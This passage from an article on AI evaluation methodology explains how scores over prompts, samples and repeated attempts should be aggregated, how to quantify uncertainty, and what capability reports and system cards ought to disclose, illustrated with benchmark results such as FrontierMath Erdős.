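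How much help is fair also depends on what the user already knows. A programmer will paste in the error message, and a chemist may know four steps of a procedure and need only the fifth. Withholding the four steps would test the model for a user who knows no chemistry. The evaluator should supply what the intended user would have and withhold anything found only in the answer key. Knowing "if s, then φ" was a poor result for the model that couldn't name the Olympic city, but it is as useful as knowing φ when the user already knows s.

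## How an evaluator should aggregate and report

Suppose an evaluator asks a model five questions under each of four prompts, drawing ten samples for each question and prompt. The model counts as answering a question correctly under a prompt if at least nine of the ten samples are correct. The correct answer to question e is q.

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
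| a | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| b | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| c | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| d | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| e | Wrong, but states p | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, but states "p implies q" |

The evaluator can turn these twenty results into at least five different scores:

| Score | What counts | Value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | a | 20% | The model reliably answers this share of the questions whichever of the four prompts someone uses. |
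| Average | 7 of the 20 results | 35% | With a question and a prompt picked at random, the model is reliable this often. |
| Best single prompt | a and b, or a and c | 40% | Someone who uses one well-chosen prompt throughout gets this share. |
| Some prompt | a, b and c | 60% | For this share of the questions, at least one of the prompts works. |
| Pooled, with a combining step | a, b, c and e | 80% | The model and a stated procedure together reach this share. |

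The first score corresponds to E_G, the fourth to S_G and the last to D_G with a limit on the combining step. The average and the best single prompt have no counterpart in the logic. If the combining step keeps every right answer it receives, the five scores can tie but never change order.

### What a reader needs to know about each score

To interpret the every-prompt and some-prompt scores, a reader needs to know the number of prompts and the rule for choosing them. Adding a fifth prompt that failed on question a but succeeded on question d would change the every-prompt score to 0% and the some-prompt score to 80%.

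The average depends on how much weight each prompt gets. If 70% of users write prompt 2 and the rest are split equally among the other prompts, the weighted average is 26%. If 70% write prompt 1 instead, it is 38%.

Readers need to know how many prompts the best single prompt was chosen from and how it scored on questions that weren't used to choose it. In this example, prompts 1, 3 and 4 tie at 40%, but prompt 4 solves a different pair of questions from prompts 1 and 3.

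The some-prompt score, like pass@k, assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer. A user who tries all four prompts on question c gets one right answer and three wrong ones.

The pooled score needs the most explanation because the same outputs can give 20% or 80%, depending on the combining step. To reach 80%, that step has to join the two premises of e and pick the right answers to b and c from among the wrong ones. A majority vote on the final answers might get only question a right, because b splits two against two, the right answer to c has one vote, and no final answer to e is right. Cautious pooling would also settle only a if the answers to b and c contradict one another.

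### Matching scores to purposes

The every-prompt score comes closest to measuring reliability in use, because hospital staff will word the same question in different ways and a system that works for only some wordings isn't reliable. A reliable system also has to succeed when a task is repeated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) recommends pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass^10 of about 35%, so even the table's threshold of nine in ten is low for a task that someone repeats all day.

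To measure ordinary performance, the evaluator should average results across prompts, weighting each kind of prompt by how often people write it. A developer whose product uses one fixed prompt should instead report how that prompt does on new questions.

The some-prompt score, or pass@k if the user repeats one prompt, describes what a persistent user could obtain if they can tell when they have succeeded. The pooled score describes what a coordinated group could reach, but only with the combining step and budget that the evaluator tested. If the instances exchange messages, the pooled score also depends on the protocol they use.

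The choice of score can change which of two models looks better. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of Qwen-3.8-27B, with and without extra reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. The training raised the average success rate on banking support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%. But over all the tasks, the difference was no longer statistically significant when each model had five attempts, and it almost disappeared with 20. A bank that wants the job done at the first attempt should therefore prefer the trained version, while someone worried about what a persistent user might extract has little reason to consider either version safer.

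An average also hides which tasks changed. The trained version succeeded less often than the original on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, although some of those drops were probably due to chance.

### Advertising an ability and ruling out a danger

Suppose question e is about tax and a developer advertises that the model can answer it. Customers who ask it will get a wrong answer under all four prompts, so the developer has claimed too much. Now suppose q is a missing step in making a weapon. If the evaluator reports that no prompt elicited q, a reader may conclude that the model can't help, even though a user could easily deduce q from the model's answers under two of the prompts.

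An advertiser does harm by overstating what a model can do, and someone who rules out a danger does harm by understating it. A cautious choice for one purpose is therefore often a reckless choice for the other:

| Choice | Cautious when advertising | Cautious when ruling out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those that customers will write | The best that an attacker could find |
| Success threshold | High, such as nine in ten | Low, such as one in a hundred |
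| Judge | Rejects doubtful answers | Also counts near misses that an expert could repair |
| Combining step | None, unless the product includes it | The best that an attacker could afford |
| Version of the model | The product as sold | One without refusals, if attackers may get past them |

One success refutes a claim that a model can't do something, but failures rarely prove the claim and can look more conclusive than they are. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt fails, even if the chance of success isn't zero. An evaluator who finds no successes should therefore report the search as well as the result, for example that 40 testers with a week and $50,000 of computing found no prompt that worked.

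### Inferring ability from varied prompts

The average in the worked table describes four prompts, but most readers want to know about wordings that nobody tried. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, work out what that inference requires. They write the observed score on question i as

y_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i,

where θ_i is the model's true performance on the question, s(x_i) is the amount by which the particular wording x_i raises or lowers it, and ε_i is chance. They assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question.

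One wording is therefore not enough to determine θ_i. If a model scores 80%, its true performance could be 70% if the wording adds ten points, or 90% if it subtracts ten. More samples reduce ε_i but don't distinguish these cases. More questions may not help either, because whoever writes a benchmark tends to phrase all its questions similarly, so the effects of wording may not cancel out. Jo and Wilson propose creating many rewordings of each question, as varied as possible, and averaging over them.

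Jo and Wilson tried this with seven open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the score with the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, tested on two sets of questions, the difference was at most 8 points. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, though Jo and Wilson expect the problem to remain for questions near the limit of what a model can do.

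The assumption that wording effects average to zero is true partly by definition, because a model's "true performance" is its average over some population of wordings. An evaluator who chooses a different population measures something else. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings for one of the question sets, and they may not resemble what people type.

Jo and Wilson measure uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random, allowing repeats, and records how much the average score varies. It draws each question together with all its rewordings, because they are not separate questions. In the worked table, the five questions have average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. The overall average is 35%, with a standard error of about 19 points by the usual formula. An evaluator who treated the 20 results as 20 independent questions would get about 11 points and overstate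 the precision.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same warning for repeated attempts. With M questions and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + w/(NM),

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between questions, and w is the average of p(1 − p) for success rates p. More attempts shrink only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, and pooling all 400 results gave 2.5.

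Jo and Wilson also propose an adaptive test like those in some school examinations. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each question a known difficulty, and it always selects the question that would reveal most about that ability. In their experiments it reached similar precision with only 4% to 27% of the questions. But estimating the difficulties requires earlier results from many models. A single number for ability also can't represent the pattern in the worked table, where prompt 1 elicits b without c and prompt 4 elicits c without b. Both of Jo and Wilson's methods average out such differences, so they suit claims about ordinary performance but not about what a persistent user could find.

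### When finite tests can certify a capability

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies when a limited number of tests can justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. The answer differs sharply between claims about averages and claims about every case.

For averages, suppose that a developer wants to estimate a model's success rate for m groups of users, each with its own mix of prompts, and wants every estimate to be within ε of the truth. If the groups' prompts don't overlap, the developer has to test each group separately, which takes on the order of m/ε² tests. If they do overlap, the developer can draw prompts from one common mix q and use each result for several groups. For group i, a result on prompt z gets the weight p_i(z)/q(z), where p_i is that group's mix. The number of tests is then at most on the order of

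(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. V, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best common mix fits the group it fits worst. For a given q, one calculates the average of (p_i/q − 1)² over prompts drawn from q for each group and takes the largest. V is the smallest value that any q can achieve.

For example, suppose a thousand groups each draw prompts evenly from a different half of one pool. If the developer tests prompts drawn evenly from the whole pool, each result has weight 2 for the groups that use the prompt and 0 for the others. Both (2 − 1)² and (0 − 1)² are 1, so V is at most 1. The number of tests needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

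This guarantee holds regardless of how the model works, but only if the developer knows each group's mix of prompts. Few developers know that precisely, especially before release. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for many natural ways of testing, but they have not yet proved it for all of them.

Claims about every case are much harder to certify. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion problems that add two whole numbers below 1,048,576. One model might solve them all, while another fails only on a block of about 275,000 consecutive problems, such as those where the first number is 500,000 and the second lies in a certain range. If the block could be anywhere, a million tests will miss it at least three-quarters of the time, and the evaluator then can't tell the two models apart. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for Boolean circuits,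 which are simple networks of logic gates, and show that choosing later tests based on earlier results doesn't remove the difficulty.

The same million tests are good evidence about the model's average performance. If the evaluator picks the problems at random and the model makes no mistakes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below about three in a million, but can't conclude that the model is always right. "The model answers correctly under every admissible prompt" and "no admissible prompt elicits this procedure" are both claims about every case. Someone trying to rule out a danger would want to make the second kind of claim.

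The proof covers the worst case, and a real model's failures may be easier to find. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function (whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even). A few random tests are then enough, because any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half the inputs. In general, the evaluator needs some reason to think that tested and untested cases are alike. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for language models but haven't proved them.

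### Fixed runs and further attempts: FrontierMath Erdős

Two runs can produce three different scores, depending on how they are combined. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of 48 research-level problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight problems at least once, so it solved four in both runs. Its score is 8% if a problem has to be solved in both runs, 13% if the runs are averaged, and 17% if one success is enough.

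In a larger example from September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose the conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could delegate work to subagents and search a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access.

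A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets or a different set-up. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
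| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures in every attempt and 7% in at least one. Averaging the success rates of all 68 conjectures gives about 4.7%. These three figures mix different budgets and set-ups, so only the 3% from the fixed run is suitable for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore states twice that the further attempts are not a benchmark score.

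At $300 per attempt, the fixed run would cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost more than $60,000 each. GPT-6 Astra can solve five of these conjectures, but a mathematician with $300 and one conjecture should expect much less than that suggests.

The failures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and solved none. If it had a one-in-three chance per attempt of solving one of them, as it may have had on conjecture 548, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time.

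Requiring a Lean proof may also understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose a budgeting mistake. They used an older model's prices because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's, and the older prices turned out to be about half as high. Most attempts therefore cost well over $500. They recalculated the costs afterwards and removed one success, on conjecture 1, because it had cost $405. They couldn't correct for the effect on the model's behaviour. When it had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

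Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page separately lists solutions from the benchmark run, Epoch AI's other attempts and outsiders. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people announce successes but not failures. Nobody knows how many outside attempts failed, so the 17 solutions can't be used as a success rate for any model.

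### Current reporting practice

Reports from 2026 differ in how much of this information they give. The UK's AI Security Institute sets a good example by reporting numbers of attempts. According to gentic.news, it found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. From these figures, a reader can calculate the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is about 89% for GPT-5.5 and 97% for Claude Mythos Preview if the attempts are independent and the rates are accurate. With so few attempts, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

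An evaluation also needs to define "attempt". Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation*, warn against applying the pass@k formula to the unit tests of a single program. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed, but counting the tests as attempts gives it a pass@5 of 98%.

Costs can mislead if they leave out failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. It uses the same version of the benchmark for both models and gives results by level of difficulty, with neither model solving any task at the highest level. It also reports that successful runs were much cheaper with GPT-6 Astra, assuming equal prices per token. This is useful for comparing the two models, but a buyer also has to pay for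 failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the fixed run on the Erdős conjectures cost $218 and $247, each about a fortieth of the cost per solution with failures included.

Comparisons should also use the same tasks for every model. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, OpenAI left out nine of Fable 5.2's tasks because a fallback model had been used on them. Excluding them may be sensible, since the results don't reflect Fable 5.2 alone. But unless OpenAI also excluded those nine tasks from its own model's score, the two scores cover different tasks.

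Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* repeats two of Anthropic's claims. In one experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. In another, Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 protein shells it attempted. The protein result includes the number of attempts, so it supports a success rate for proteins chosen in the same way. The operating system is a single success, so it shows what a group of that size can do, but not how often it would succeed or whether far fewer agents would have been enough.

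Developers' system cards, which report a model's safety tests, also contain claims that a danger is absent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model doesn't reach the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model has weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. That is a better argument than a low score alone because it identifies what the model lacks. It applies less clearly when an expert uses the model and can make up for its weaknesses, so that case needs a test with skilled people. Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity attack that gets round the model's safeguards, which is the right way to report a search that found nothing.

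The card also names the version of the model behind some results. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. Testing this variant gives a better upper estimate of the danger than testing a version that refuses, but it doesn't show what a customer would get.

Reports should also be dated and list any corrections. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the medical scores in its system card for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation, and it recorded the change in a public log (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who quotes a score from a system card should give the date of the version they used.

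### What a report should state

- Members: which prompts, samples or instances the evaluator used, how many, who or what chose them, and which version of the model produced them.
- Success threshold: how often a member has to be right, and whether the score requires every member, an average or at least one.
- Budget: attempts, tokens, money and time for each task, including the failures and the work of finding prompts.
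- Combining step: the person, program or model that drew one answer from several, the rule for choosing what to combine, and the budget for doing so.
- Judge: who or what decided that an answer was right, how often that judge makes mistakes, and whether the intended user could make the same check.
- Help supplied: hints, examples, documents, tools and training, and anything that came from the answer key.
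- Controls: what guessing would score, how the combiner does without the model's answers, how one agent does with the whole group's budget, and how the chosen prompt does on new questions.
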